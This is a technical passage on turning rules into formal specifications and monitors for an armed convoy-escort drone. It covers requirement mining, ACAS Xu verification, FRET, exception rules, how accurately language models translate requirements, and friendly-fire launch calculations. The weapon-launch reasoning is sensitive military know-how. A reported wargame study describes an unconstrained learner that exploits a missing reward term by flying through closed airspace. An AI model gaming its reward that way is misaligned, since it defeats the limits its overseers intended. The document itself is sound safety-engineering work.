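To plot error against distance, testers must already know that distance matters and what counts as an error. Engineers who have a working machine but no written requirements can let a program do more of the search for them. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, by Jin, Donzé and colleagues, presents such a method for industrial control systems, whose requirements are often imprecise, changing or unknown. The method uses a closed-loop model, which simulates a controller together with the machine it controls.

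An engineer first chooses a template, a formula with blanks where the numbers should be. Jin and colleagues write it in a parametric form of signal temporal logic, which makes statements about measured quantities over time. A template for the convoy drone might be:

□ (airborne → dist(drone, truck) ≥ d)

Next, the program fits d to recorded runs. If the drone's closest approach in 50 simulated flights is 41 metres, the tightest value that fits them all is 41. A second program then varies the wind and the trucks' braking to search for a flight that violates the formula. Signal temporal logic makes this easier because it measures by how much a flight satisfies or violates the formula. A flight that never comes closer than 45 metres satisfies it by 4 metres, and the program can keep adjusting the wind to shrink that margin.

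Suppose the search program finds a flight that comes within 33 metres. The fitting program adds this counterexample to its recordings and lowers d to 33. The two programs alternate until the search finds no flight closer than d, which might by then be 31 metres.

Some counterexamples rule out the template altogether. The engineer might propose that the drone returns to the road within T seconds of losing its radio link. If in one run it circles a hill until its battery is empty, no value of T fits, and the engineer has to drop the template or add a condition. A template with two blanks can have more than one tightest pair of values. After a gust, the drone might get back to within 20 metres of its path in 5 seconds and to within 8 metres in 10 seconds. Both pairs are as tight as the test results allow, so the engineer has to choose between them.

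A flight that comes within 25 metres may exist even if the search finds none, because the program may have missed it or the simulator may leave out the gusts that real hills produce. Engineers can add stricter checks. Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues (2016), in *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification*, combined mining with model checking for car software at Toyota. People still choose the template, and if it mentions only distance, the program will never discover that the drone comes too close whenever a truck's beacon fails.

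### ACAS Xu: copying an older system

When a neural network replaces a system that people already trust, engineers can derive the properties it must satisfy from the old system's behaviour. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second).

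The collision-avoidance system's developers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to replace the table, using less than three megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. It takes five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and scores each possible piece of advice, and the lowest score is the best.

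Earlier testers had run ACAS Xu through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even a perfect record would only have bounded the failure rate at about two in a million, without ruling out a bad answer between the tested points. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can rule out such answers for a whole range of inputs, and applied it to ten properties.

The ten describe what the researchers expected of a sound replacement for the table. The networks should not order unnecessary turns, should give consistent advice throughout regions where the right answer is the same, and should not order strong turns when the aircraft will stay at different heights for a long time. Property 3 covers an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

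1,500 ≤ distance ≤ 1,800 feet, bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, intruder's heading at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder's speed ≥ 960 feet per second → "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score

The program proved this for all 42 networks it was meant to cover. But the property is much narrower than its plain-English description. At those speeds the aircraft are less than a second apart, and even the strongest turn would move one sideways by only about seven metres. Telling the pilot that all is clear would be wrong, but a network could satisfy property 3 and still give its warning far too late.

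Two of the failures led to different responses. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Property 8 required one network, whose previous advice was a weak left turn, to either continue that turn or advise "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation was large. The program found an input that violated this property and for which the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. The researchers had already seen signs of this discrepancy in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network.

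Here the table was the standard of correctness. But *Reluplex* also reports that a network can sometimes outperform the table, because the network's output varies smoothly while the table's jumps between stored points. A network that improves on the table could therefore violate a property copied from it, and any mistake in the table would carry over into the property.

The ten properties are still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes them among the scored benchmarks, with properties 1 to 4 applied to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. This gives 186 problems, each with a limit of 116 seconds. In 2017 some took hours or days, and the program ran out of time on property 7, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. Tools now solve many of the problems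 in seconds, and they appear to have found a violation of property 7. Other researchers make harder problems from the ACAS Xu ones by rewriting the networks so that they behave identically but are more difficult to verify.

Verification tools have improved enormously in nine years, while the ten properties have stayed the same. Solving the benchmark quickly is good evidence about a tool, but it is little evidence about whether ten properties are enough for a safe aircraft, which the competition was not designed to test.

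### Making a fault official

Taking limits from a machine's behaviour seems backwards, because engineers are supposed to check a design against its requirements. Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues raise this objection to their own method in *Mining Requirements from Closed Loop Control Models*. If a programming error sometimes lets the convoy drone sink to 12 metres above a truck, a mining program will report d = 12. If engineers then adopt that number as the limit, later versions with the same error will pass.

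Supporters reply that a mined formula is only a proposal. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* describes the formulas as "de facto" specifications that an engineer refines into formal requirements. These replace the existing requirement documents, which often aren't translated into concrete design goals. An engineer who sees "12 metres" can ask why the drone ever flew that low, and may find the error sooner than by reading code.

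Reviewing mined limits works well when the number looks wrong, but less well for a limit such as 31 metres, which would seem reasonable even if the right limit were 40. Reviewers who see the mined number first may persuade themselves that it is right. They could guard against this by writing down their own limit beforehand and investigating any large difference.

Experts also need a reason, independent of the machine's behaviour, for accepting a limit. The ACAS Xu researchers could explain that the networks broke property 2 because they tend to repeat earlier advice, but that doesn't show the behaviour is safe. One argument for its safety might be that an unnecessary turn far from any intruder wastes only a little fuel. Recording that reason would let a later engineer reconsider the decision if the aircraft began to fly in crowded airspace, where an unnecessary turn might take it towards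 another aircraft.

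## Translating sentences into formulas and finding faults in them

The convoy drone's engineers usually receive a rule as a sentence, whether it comes from a directive, a hazard analysis, an order or an interview. Somebody has to rewrite the sentence as a formula before software can check the rule. Several formulas may fit the same sentence, and the choice between them can determine whether the drone fires.

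### A warning before an attack

Suppose the commander adds this rule: "The drone shall attack a vehicle only after the soldiers have warned its driver." An engineer starts by asking what each term means and which signal could show it:

| Words in the rule | Meaning agreed with the commander | Signal available to the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The launch of a missile, not its impact | The launch command |
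| Vehicle | Any vehicle other than the twelve trucks | The vision network's label and the trucks' beacons |
| Warned | A soldier has fired a flare towards the vehicle | A message from the flare launcher with the time and direction |
| Only after | Between 5 and 60 seconds after the flare | The drone's clock |

The third row already loses part of what the commander meant. The commander cares whether the driver knows about the danger, but the drone can detect only that a soldier fired a flare, so a driver who was looking the other way counts as warned.

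"Only after" needs two numbers. Drivers need time to react, so the commander sets a minimum of 5 seconds. The maximum of 60 seconds is there because a farmer who saw a flare this morning shouldn't count as warned tonight. The engineer writes:

□ (launch at x → 5 ≤ seconds since the latest flare at x ≤ 60)

Next, the engineer has to read the formula back to the commander, who knows what the rule is for but may not know any logic. Concrete cases work better than symbols. If the soldiers fired a flare at a pickup 20 seconds ago, the formula allows a launch, and the commander agrees. If they fired it an hour ago, the formula forbids a launch, and the commander agrees again. But if they fired one flare 20 seconds ago and another 2 seconds ago, the formula forbids a launch because it considers only the latest flare. The commander objects, since soldiers who fired a flare every four seconds would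 disarm their own escort. The engineer corrects the formula:

□ (launch at x → once[5, 60] flare at x)

Here "once[5, 60]" means "at some moment between 5 and 60 seconds ago", so extra flares no longer reset the clock. The two formulas give the same result whenever the soldiers fire a single flare, so a test with one flare would not reveal the difference.

Both formulas also assume that the drone can keep track of which vehicle is x. If two pickups cross in a cloud of dust and the tracking software swaps them, a warning given to one driver will count as a warning to the other, who never received one.

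### Ready-made patterns

Many robot missions raise the same translation problems, so *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) catalogues 22 solutions, called patterns. They are drawn from 245 requirements in robotics papers. Each pattern has a description, known uses and a template in temporal logic.

They illustrate the need with a robot that must visit a kitchen and an office, in that order. An expert might write:

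◇ (kitchen and ◇ office)

A robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again satisfies this formula. To rule that out, the engineer has to add a second condition:

(not office) U kitchen

The difference might not matter for a robot that delivers mail, but it matters if the convoy drone must check a bridge and then lead the trucks across. With only the first formula, the drone could lead them over an unchecked bridge, as long as it later checked the bridge and crossed again.

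Menghi and colleagues found that their patterns could express 1,154 of 1,251 existing mission specifications, or 92 per cent. But the catalogue leaves out explicit times, so it wouldn't help with the 5 and 60 seconds in the warning rule.

### FRET and its restricted English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH and generates the formulas for them. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe its current form. The warning rule might become:

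in escort_mode whenever launch Drone shall immediately satisfy recent_flare

The sentence gives a scope (escort mode), a condition (a launch), a component (the drone), a timing (immediately) and a response (there was a recent flare). Engineers can also add a probability. FRET cannot directly express a window from 5 to 60 seconds, because its time windows must start at zero. The engineer therefore has to compute "recent_flare" in separate code, which also needs checking.

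Restricted English is still easy to misread. For a sentence like "Drone shall before launch satisfy flare_fired", which sounds like the commander's rule, FRET generates a formula that forbids launches until the first flare but doesn't restrict any launch after it. One flare in the morning would therefore permit attacks all day. If the engineer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", and no recording can show that such a requirement was violated.

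The words "upon" and "whenever" also differ in a way that matters. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used FRET for a robot that helps people get dressed. One of their requirements is that the robot stops moving when it loses track of the user:

Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

"Upon" applies only at the moment the robot loses track of the user. The formula therefore allows the robot to start moving again an instant later, even if it still can't locate the user. With "whenever", it would have to stay still until it found the user again.

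The team began with 146 sentences from a hazard analysis and ended with 117 distinct FRETISH requirements. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. The team had to replace vague words with numbers. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one requirement and five time steps in another, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9, which a robot that missed one possible collision in ten would satisfy. FRET can show that a number is missing but cannot supply it, so the team relied on the expert's experience of laboratory experiments.

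This amount of effort seems typical. Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours with engineers from the aerospace company RTX confirming that the formulas for 21 requirements had the intended meaning. The engineers found FRET quick to learn overall, but said that novices could not rely on intuition to understand its conditions and modes.

### How a formula becomes a monitor

A monitor is a program that evaluates a formula while the machine runs. Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, describe how NASA planned to generate monitors for ICAROUS, its software for autonomous drones. Their example requires a drone in flight to stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from any other aircraft:

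□ (flying → horizontal distance > 250 or vertical distance > 50)

They also describe the corresponding setting as 250 feet horizontally *and* 50 feet vertically. That wording is natural, but a formula with "and" would count two aircraft at the same height as breaking the rule even if they were ten miles apart.

The formula becomes a working monitor in four steps:

1. FRET produces a version that refers only to the present and the past, because a monitor cannot observe the future.
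2. Ogma, another NASA tool, translates this version into Copilot, a language for writing monitors.
3. The Copilot compiler turns it into C code that runs in predictable time and memory.
4. Engineers connect each variable in the formula to a real signal on the aircraft.

During a flight, the main program copies the latest measurements into the monitor's variables and calls the function step(). If the measurements violate the formula, the monitor calls a second function, the handler, which engineers have to write themselves. In *Monitoring ROS2*, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) automated much of the fourth step for robots that use a common software framework. Engineers list which signal supplies each variable, and Ogma generates the connecting code.

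A monitor only detects violations. If the convoy drone's monitor checked only actual launches, it would detect a violation after the missile had left. Engineers should have it check proposed launches instead, and write a handler that blocks any that violate the specification.

FRET accepts any variable name, so a mistake in the fourth step can make a correct formula check the wrong signal. In the design by Perez and colleagues, the monitor sends a message only when it finds a violation. A monitor with a disconnected input could therefore send no messages, just as it would if the robot were safe.

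Dutle and colleagues also note that a new requirement means generating a new monitor and reinstalling the software before the flight. They suggest including common monitors in advance, with blanks for the numbers. This is similar to the fixed menu that would let a commander change rules of engagement in the field.

### Rules with "unless"

The commander's warning rule needs an exception for a vehicle that is already firing on the convoy. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) presents a language for such rules, known as SLEEC rules. Each rule specifies a response to an event, and "unless" introduces an exception, which can have exceptions of its own. Lawyers and ethicists helped identify the rules for the paper's two examples, a firefighting drone and a dressing robot.

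One rule makes the firefighting drone sound an alarm when its camera starts. If a person is nearby, it flies home instead, to avoid startling them. If the air is hotter than 35°C, it does neither, because the heat suggests a fire and filming becomes more important than privacy. When more than one exception applies, the drone follows the last one, so on a hot summer afternoon it could film bystanders without sounding an alarm, even though nothing was burning.

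In the same style, the warning rule might be:

when VehicleEntersZone then not Launch within 5 seconds
unless vehicleFiring
unless civilianNearby then not Launch within 5 seconds

The first exception lifts the five-second ban if the vehicle is firing, and the second restores it if a civilian is also nearby. If an engineer reversed the order of the two exceptions, the drone could fire immediately despite the civilian. The ordering is a value judgment about the soldiers' safety and the civilian's, so the commander has to see it.

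Yaman and colleagues translate their rules into a mathematical notation for timed events, then use a model checker to look for conflicts and redundancy. A rule is redundant if obeying another rule always satisfies it. For example, "sound the alarm within 2 seconds" makes "sound the alarm" redundant when both have the same trigger. Two rules conflict if some situation makes it impossible to obey both. For example, the 2-second rule conflicts with a rule that forbids alarms near people for a minute after the camera starts if the alarm is triggered near people just after the camera starts.

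Logicians disagree about what "unless" means. "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" could mean only that at least one of the two things is true, which would allow the robot to open the curtains on an undressed user. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, avoid the word and write a chain of tests:

1. If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains.
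2. If the user is undressed but highly distressed, it opens them anyway.
3. In every other case, it leaves them closed.

They also replace some yes-or-no conditions with degrees between 0 and 1. In their example, a user gives tops 0.4 and trousers or skirts 0.5, and counts as dressed once the total reaches 0.8. A shirt and trousers total 0.9, while one sock and a hat total 0.23. To assess whether someone is "highly distressed", the robot combines age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate.

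Graded scores let a rule use evidence that is neither clearly present nor clearly absent, but the robot still has to open the curtains or leave them closed, so somebody has to set a threshold. The arithmetic can also go wrong. Assadi and Inverardi give a formula that adds the best score for each kind of garment, but their procedure adds only *distinct* scores. If a user rates tops and trousers at 0.5 each, the formula gives 1.0 and the procedure gives 0.5, so only the formula classifies the person as dressed. A commander who approved a score for "hostile intent" would need to know which calculation the drone used.

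### How accurately language models translate

Engineers can also ask a language model for the formula. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six models to translate 15 requirements from software documents, five times each, and checked all 450 formulas by hand. GPT-5.2 did best, with 83 per cent of its attempts correct, and GPT-5 mini did worst, with 63 per cent.

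The choice of requirement mattered more than the choice of model. The models translated some requirements correctly every time, but succeeded in only 17 per cent of attempts at one that allows operators to override an automatic mode except under two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT-5 mini wrote a formula of this form:

□ (automatic mode and not EMCON and not HERO → override permitted next)

This formula specifies when an override is permitted but doesn't forbid one under EMCON or HERO. The same mistake in the convoy's third rule would produce "if the commander has authorised force, the drone may launch", which doesn't forbid the drone from launching without authorisation. The arrow has to run from the launch to the authorisation.

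The most common errors were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases), defining a term badly (29) and writing a formula that some violations would satisfy (23). The models all date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

Accuracy also depends on the task. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. It found 98.5 per cent of the basic terms but got only 49 of the formulas right. In one case, a navigation system had to average two sensors "unless" the satellite signal returned. GPT-4o treated the missing signal as a condition for starting to average and omitted the instruction to continue until the signal returned. The team got 88.4 per cent of formulas right when a language model only had to break each requirement into nested parts and a conventional program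 assembled the formula.

In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o got 8.3 per cent of its translations right, or 14.7 per cent after seeing five examples. It often invented terms or used names that didn't match the list supplied. Newcomb and Ochoa let their models choose the names used in the formulas, which is easier. The convoy drone's formulas must use the names of its real signals, so the *NeuroNL2LTL* test is closer to what its engineers need. The formulas also need thresholds and units, which most translation research leaves out, according to *ReasonSTL* (2026).

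Models make similar errors with legal text. The model in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) tended to turn rules such as "stop until the light turns green" into permanent bans. It captured many exceptions with "unless" but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules took priority. With an early prompt, a model in *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) turned a permission into an obligation, an error that would change "may fire" to "must fire" in a weapon's specification. Later prompts avoided this error.

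Errors that look plausible are the most dangerous. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that researchers accepted incorrect translations of three legal statements and noticed the errors only while preparing the paper.

One way to catch such errors is to translate a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a program does this and compares the two formulas. If they differ, it looks for the step that failed and tries to repair it. The researchers applied this method to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas. However, the method can miss some errors. GPT-5 mini's formula would translate back into English as "in automatic mode, operators may override unless EMCON or HERO applies", which reads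 almost like the original and could produce the same faulty formula again.

It may be safer to have the model write FRETISH, which an engineer can read, and let FRET generate the formula. Mavridou and colleagues found this significantly more accurate than direct translation in one of their projects. For classified rules of engagement, engineers would also need a model that runs inside a secure network. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) lists several translators that run entirely on local models with up to 14 billion parameters.

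### Checking the specification itself

Engineers can find many faults in a specification before they build the drone. A set of rules is *consistent* if at least one possible flight satisfies all of them. It is *realisable* if some drone could satisfy them all whatever the enemy, the weather and the people on the road did. Realisability is harder to achieve because the drone does not control these conditions.

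FRET's realisability check found a conflict in the dressing robot's requirements. One requires the robot to confirm an ambiguous or risky command immediately. Another requires it to use more than one kind of input before confirming an incomplete spoken command. When a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot must confirm it immediately and also wait. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a correction and ran the check again, but they don't report the result. The checker also timed out on several groups of requirements, and it doesn't account for probabilities.

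When a set of rules is too complex for such a check, simulation can provide weaker evidence. Researchers working on spacecraft that inspect other spacecraft adapted their constraints from earlier safety requirements for automatic manoeuvring. They ran randomised simulations to show that a safety filter could enforce every constraint at once. Unlike a proof of realisability, these simulations cover only the situations sampled.

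A formula can also be true only because its condition never occurred. The warning rule holds on any flight without a launch, so a thousand such flights provide no evidence that the drone obeys it. Engineers call this *vacuity* and can check for it by confirming that the condition occurred during the tests.

Probabilities make vacuity easier to miss. Suppose a rule requires a probability of at least 95 per cent that "if a vehicle enters the zone, the drone alerts the commander". If vehicles enter on only one flight in a hundred, a drone that never alerts anyone meets the rule, because the statement is true on the 99 per cent of flights with no vehicle. Mavridou and colleagues placed the probability after the condition in FRETISH for this reason. The rule then becomes "if a vehicle enters the zone, then with a probability of at least 95 per cent the drone alerts the commander", which a drone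 that never alerts anyone does not meet.

*Completeness* is the hardest property to check, because no program can list the rules that people forgot. But tools can reveal some gaps. For the dressing robot, many of the realisability failures occurred at the first moment of operation, because the requirements didn't adequately describe the robot's starting state. The convoy drone could have the same problem. An earlier rule allows a launch only if the latest confirmation of the commander's authorisation is less than two seconds old. When the drone is first switched on, it has received no confirmation, so if a programmer sets the initial age to zero, the drone can launch during its first two seconds without authorisation.

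Traceability becomes more complicated as sentences turn into formulas. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) describes an aircraft engine controller whose 14 original requirements grew to 42 after discussions with experts and a review of test cases. FRET can record the new requirements as "children" of the old ones, but this link has no logical effect, so if an engineer changes the parent, the children stay the same until somebody updates them.

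Translation can also turn two different requirements into the same formula. This happened to the dressing robot's requirements to listen for the user's voice and to stop its own audio when the user speaks. An engineer who deleted one formula as a duplicate would lose the requirement to listen. Each formula therefore needs links to all of its source sentences, which have to stay on file.

### A certification limit against a rule of engagement

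Suppose the airworthiness authority approves the convoy drone on condition that it heads home when its battery falls to 20 per cent. A rule of engagement requires the drone to keep sight of any vehicle that has ignored a warning until the vehicle leaves the zone. The two rules are consistent, because the drone can obey both on most flights, but they are not realisable together, because a vehicle may ignore a warning just as the battery reaches 20 per cent, when the drone cannot obey both.

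At that point, the drone has eight minutes of flying time left. The trip home takes five minutes, and the other three are a reserve. Engineers can separate the need to get home from the need for a reserve and put the rules in order of priority:

1. The drone shall always keep enough charge to reach its landing site.
2. The drone shall keep a vehicle that has ignored a warning in view until it leaves the zone.
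3. The drone shall start for home when its battery falls to 20 per cent.

The drone may break a rule only when it can't otherwise obey one higher on the list. Engineers have used the same idea for self-driving cars. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes planners that can relax lower-priority traffic rules when necessary.

If the pickup leaves after two minutes, the drone has these choices:

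| Action | Rule 1: reach the landing site | Rule 2: keep the pickup in view | Rule 3: leave at 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave immediately | Obeys | Breaks | Obeys |
| Watch for two minutes, then leave | Obeys | Obeys | Breaks |

The priority order selects the second action, which leaves one minute of reserve. If the pickup is still there after three minutes, rule 1 sends the drone home. If rules 2 and 3 were reversed, the drone would leave immediately, and attackers who had learned its limit could wait for it to go.

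The commander can't approve this ranking of the rules alone, because it allows the drone to break a condition of its airworthiness approval. The airworthiness authority has to accept the smaller reserve, and might do so only over empty farmland, where a drone that ran out of power would be unlikely to hit anyone. But that authority has no say over how long a convoy may go unwatched, so the commander, or whoever issued the rule of engagement, has to approve the ranking too. Neither approval can override the law of armed conflict. If the airworthiness authority refuses, rule 3 moves above rule 2, and the commander needs a second drone to take over when the first one leaves.

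## Worked example: avoiding damage to friendly forces

The first of the convoy's three rules, that the drone shall not damage friendly forces, still has no formula. Although nobody on the commander's side would dispute this rule, it is harder to specify than it sounds. Trained American crews with written rules and identification equipment shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and again in 2024, and the inquiries into those cases show the problems a formula has to handle.

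### Friend, harm and knowledge

The engineer starts by asking the commander for a list of friendly forces. It contains the twelve trucks, everyone who travels in them (including hired drivers), and any other American or allied unit on the road. The three allied trucks belong on the list even if the drone has no authority to defend them. The list excludes farmers because the second rule protects them.

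Harm here means injury or damage from the drone's own missile. Suppose the missile's fragments can injure people up to 60 metres from the impact. The drone can't measure harm in advance, so the engineer can have it measure distance instead. This substitute is rough, since a soldier behind a wall at 40 metres may be safe and a stray fragment may fly 80 metres. It also leaves out what happens to the convoy if the drone holds fire and the attackers get through.

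The drone can't keep its missile away from a soldier it has never detected, so the distance condition can apply only to known friends. These are trucks with beacons, soldiers the cameras have followed since they left a truck, and units whose positions headquarters has sent. A friend has to stay on this list after the drone loses contact. If the software deleted a truck whenever its beacon stopped transmitting, the rule would become easier to satisfy just when the drone had the least information about it.

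To protect friendly forces that are not on the list, the engineer adds an upper limit on the probability that the target itself is friendly. The commander sets this limit at 1 per cent.

### The formula and its margin

In signal temporal logic, the rule becomes:

□ (launch at x → P(x is friendly) ≤ 0.01 and □[0, 4] (dist(x, f) ≥ 60 for every known friend f))

Here □[0, 4] means "at every moment for the next four seconds", the time the missile takes to arrive. The drone can't measure future distances, so before launching it has to calculate the smallest distance possible during those four seconds.

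If no camera has seen a soldier lying in a ditch ten metres from an attacker, that soldier is neither a known friend nor the target, so a launch could satisfy both of the formula's conditions and still kill the soldier. The commander's stricter rule, that no other person may be within 60 metres of the target, helps only if the cameras can detect the people it is meant to protect.

In signal temporal logic, the margin for the distance condition is the smallest distance minus 60 metres. When "and" joins two conditions, the margin of the whole is the smaller of their two margins. Here one is in metres and the other is a probability, so a distance margin of 20 metres can't be compared directly with a probability margin of 0.005. Engineers can divide each margin by the limit in its condition, which gives 0.33 for distance and 0.5 for probability, so the distance condition is tighter. This scaling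 doesn't affect whether a launch breaks the rule, but it affects which condition a search program works on when looking for violations.

### One launch, with the errors counted

Suppose attackers are firing at the convoy from a parked pickup. The nearest truck was 140 metres from the pickup when its beacon last reported, which would leave a margin of 80 metres. But that report is three seconds old, and the truck may have been driving towards the pickup since then at the convoy's top speed of 10 metres per second.

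| | Metres |
|---|---|
| Distance from the pickup to the truck's last reported position | 140 |
| Possible error in the beacon's position | −5 |
| Possible error in the drone's estimate of the pickup's position | −8 |
| Distance the truck may have driven since the report (3 s) | −30 |
| Distance it may drive while the missile is in flight (4 s) | −40 |
| Smallest possible distance at impact | 57 |
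| Margin against the 60-metre limit | −3 |

The drone must hold fire. If the same position report were only one second old, the margin would be +17 metres and the drone could launch. Most of the lost margin comes from old data and flight time, so a more accurate satellite receiver would help much less than a more reliable radio.

The result also depends on how the engineer combines the two position errors. The table adds them, as if both were at their worst in the same direction. If they are independent, and 5 and 8 metres are each 95 per cent limits, the combined limit is √(5² + 8²), or about 9.4 metres instead of 13. The margin then becomes +0.6 metres and the same launch is allowed. Both methods are defensible, so the commander should know which one the software uses.

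With every further second without a report, the truck could have moved another 10 metres. After a minute it could be anywhere within 600 metres of its last known position, and unless the cameras detect it, the drone can hardly fire near the convoy.

### What a missing reply means

For the probability ceiling, suppose the army fits every friendly vehicle in the area with identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. The drone sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly vehicle's transponder should reply. Suppose also that friendly vehicles fail to reply 10 per cent of the time, because of a fault, a hill blocking the signal or a wrong code, and that nothing else ever replies.

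On a remote stretch of road, 50 of every 1,000 vehicles the drone meets are friendly. Five of those will be silent, as will all 950 others, so the probability that a silent vehicle is friendly is 5 in 955, or 0.5 per cent. Near a supply depot, 500 of every 1,000 vehicles are friendly. Fifty of those will be silent, as will the 500 others, so the probability rises to 50 in 550, or 9 per cent. The equipment is equally reliable in both places, but the drone may fire at a silent vehicle only on the remote road.

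Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

P(friendly, given silence) = q × m / (q × m + 1 − q)

Here q is the share of vehicles that are friendly, and m is the chance that a friendly vehicle fails to reply. If m is 10 per cent, relying on silence alone meets the ceiling only where fewer than about 9 per cent of vehicles are friendly. Someone therefore has to supply q for each stretch of road and update it when another unit moves in.

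More evidence can bring the probability down. Suppose the cameras show a feature of the silent vehicle near the depot that is ten times as common among attackers' vehicles as among friendly ones. If that evidence is independent of the missing reply, the probability falls from 9 per cent to just under 1 per cent. For soldiers on foot, who carry no transponder, m is 100 per cent, so their silence is no evidence and the probability stays at q.

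A ceiling for each launch also doesn't limit the total. A hundred launches at exactly 1 per cent would hit one friend on average.

### A penalty, an average or a hard limit

The drone's steering network learned by trial and error, and developers could train another network the same way to decide when to fire. They would have three ways to impose the rule.

The simplest is a penalty in the reward. Suppose the agent gains 5 points for hitting an enemy, loses 10 for hitting a friend and gets nothing for holding fire. If every shot hits and p is the probability that the target is friendly, a shot is worth

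5 × (1 − p) − 10 × p

on average. This is positive whenever p is below one third, so an agent that has learned the reward perfectly will fire at a target with a 30 per cent chance of being friendly. It will certainly fire at the silent vehicle near the depot. To make the agent stop at 1 per cent, the developers would have to raise the penalty from 10 to 495. Even then, the limit would depend on a number that appears to have nothing to do with friends. If someone doubled the reward for enemy hits to make a timid agent bolder, the 1 per cent limit would become about 2 per cent.

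Developers can instead set a limit on the average cost. Mathematicians call this a constrained Markov decision process. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) defines it as maximising the expected reward while keeping the expected total cost below a maximum. If each friendly hit has a cost of 1, developers can specify "at most one friendly hit per 100 engagements" without deciding how many points a friendly hit is worth. But an average allows the agent to concentrate its mistakes. If nine engagements in ten happen by day without a friendly hit, the agent can hit a friend in one of every ten engagements at dusk and still meet the limit. Hoang and colleagues add that many methods rely on cost estimates, and errors in these can make an agent too cautious or too bold.

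With a hard constraint, the agent can't launch unless the formula is true, whatever reward it expects. A separate component can enforce this by overriding the agent's command. But the constraint applies to the drone's estimates, so if the software puts p at 0.5 per cent when it is really 9 per cent, the launch goes ahead.

### Friendly losses in simulated air combat

In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in a commercial wargame. Their programs learned to plan air strikes, choosing routes, weapons and whether to attack. A mission broke the limits if a crewed aircraft was lost, returned with less than 15 per cent of its fuel, or entered closed airspace. Enemy defences caused the losses, so the study is about protecting one's own forces, not about friendly fire.

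Each method got 8,000 training missions in each of three runs. Bagci and colleagues then tested it on 3,000 new missions across five scenarios, with a target of at most 5 per cent of missions breaking a limit:

| Method | Missions that broke a limit | Worst result in any scenario and run | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint (PPO) | 44% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Limit on the average (CPO) | 1.7% | 17% | 0.50 |
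| Limit on the average (PPO-Lagrangian) | 0.4% | 5% | 0.58 |
| Limit in every scenario (HardNet-PPO) | 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.57 |
| Always stand down | 0% | 0% | 0.34 |

The unconstrained learner lost crewed aircraft in 325 missions and entered closed airspace in 1,000. Its reward counted surviving aircraft but had no term for the closed airspace, and routes through it scored slightly better.

An average can hide a bad scenario. One run of CPO met the target, breaking a limit in 3.4 per cent of its missions, but all of these came from a single scenario, where the rate was 17 per cent. PPO-Lagrangian did as well as HardNet-PPO when each program returned only its top-ranked plan. When the researchers drew plans at random from those each program might produce, PPO-Lagrangian broke a limit 174 times and HardNet-PPO 19 times.

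HardNet-PPO can choose only plans that a learned risk model has approved, but the risk model can be wrong, so the method still broke limits in 16 missions. It also missed good plans. In one scenario, the unconstrained learner twice found a plan that destroyed the target and broke no limit in 200 tests. HardNet-PPO found such a plan in only one of its three runs and stood down in the other two. During training, each violation stopped it from trying riskier plans in that scenario for about 20 missions, so it seldom collected enough successes to learn that a plan was safe. With only three runs per method, the rankings could change, but the difference between an average and a per-scenario limit follows from the definitions.

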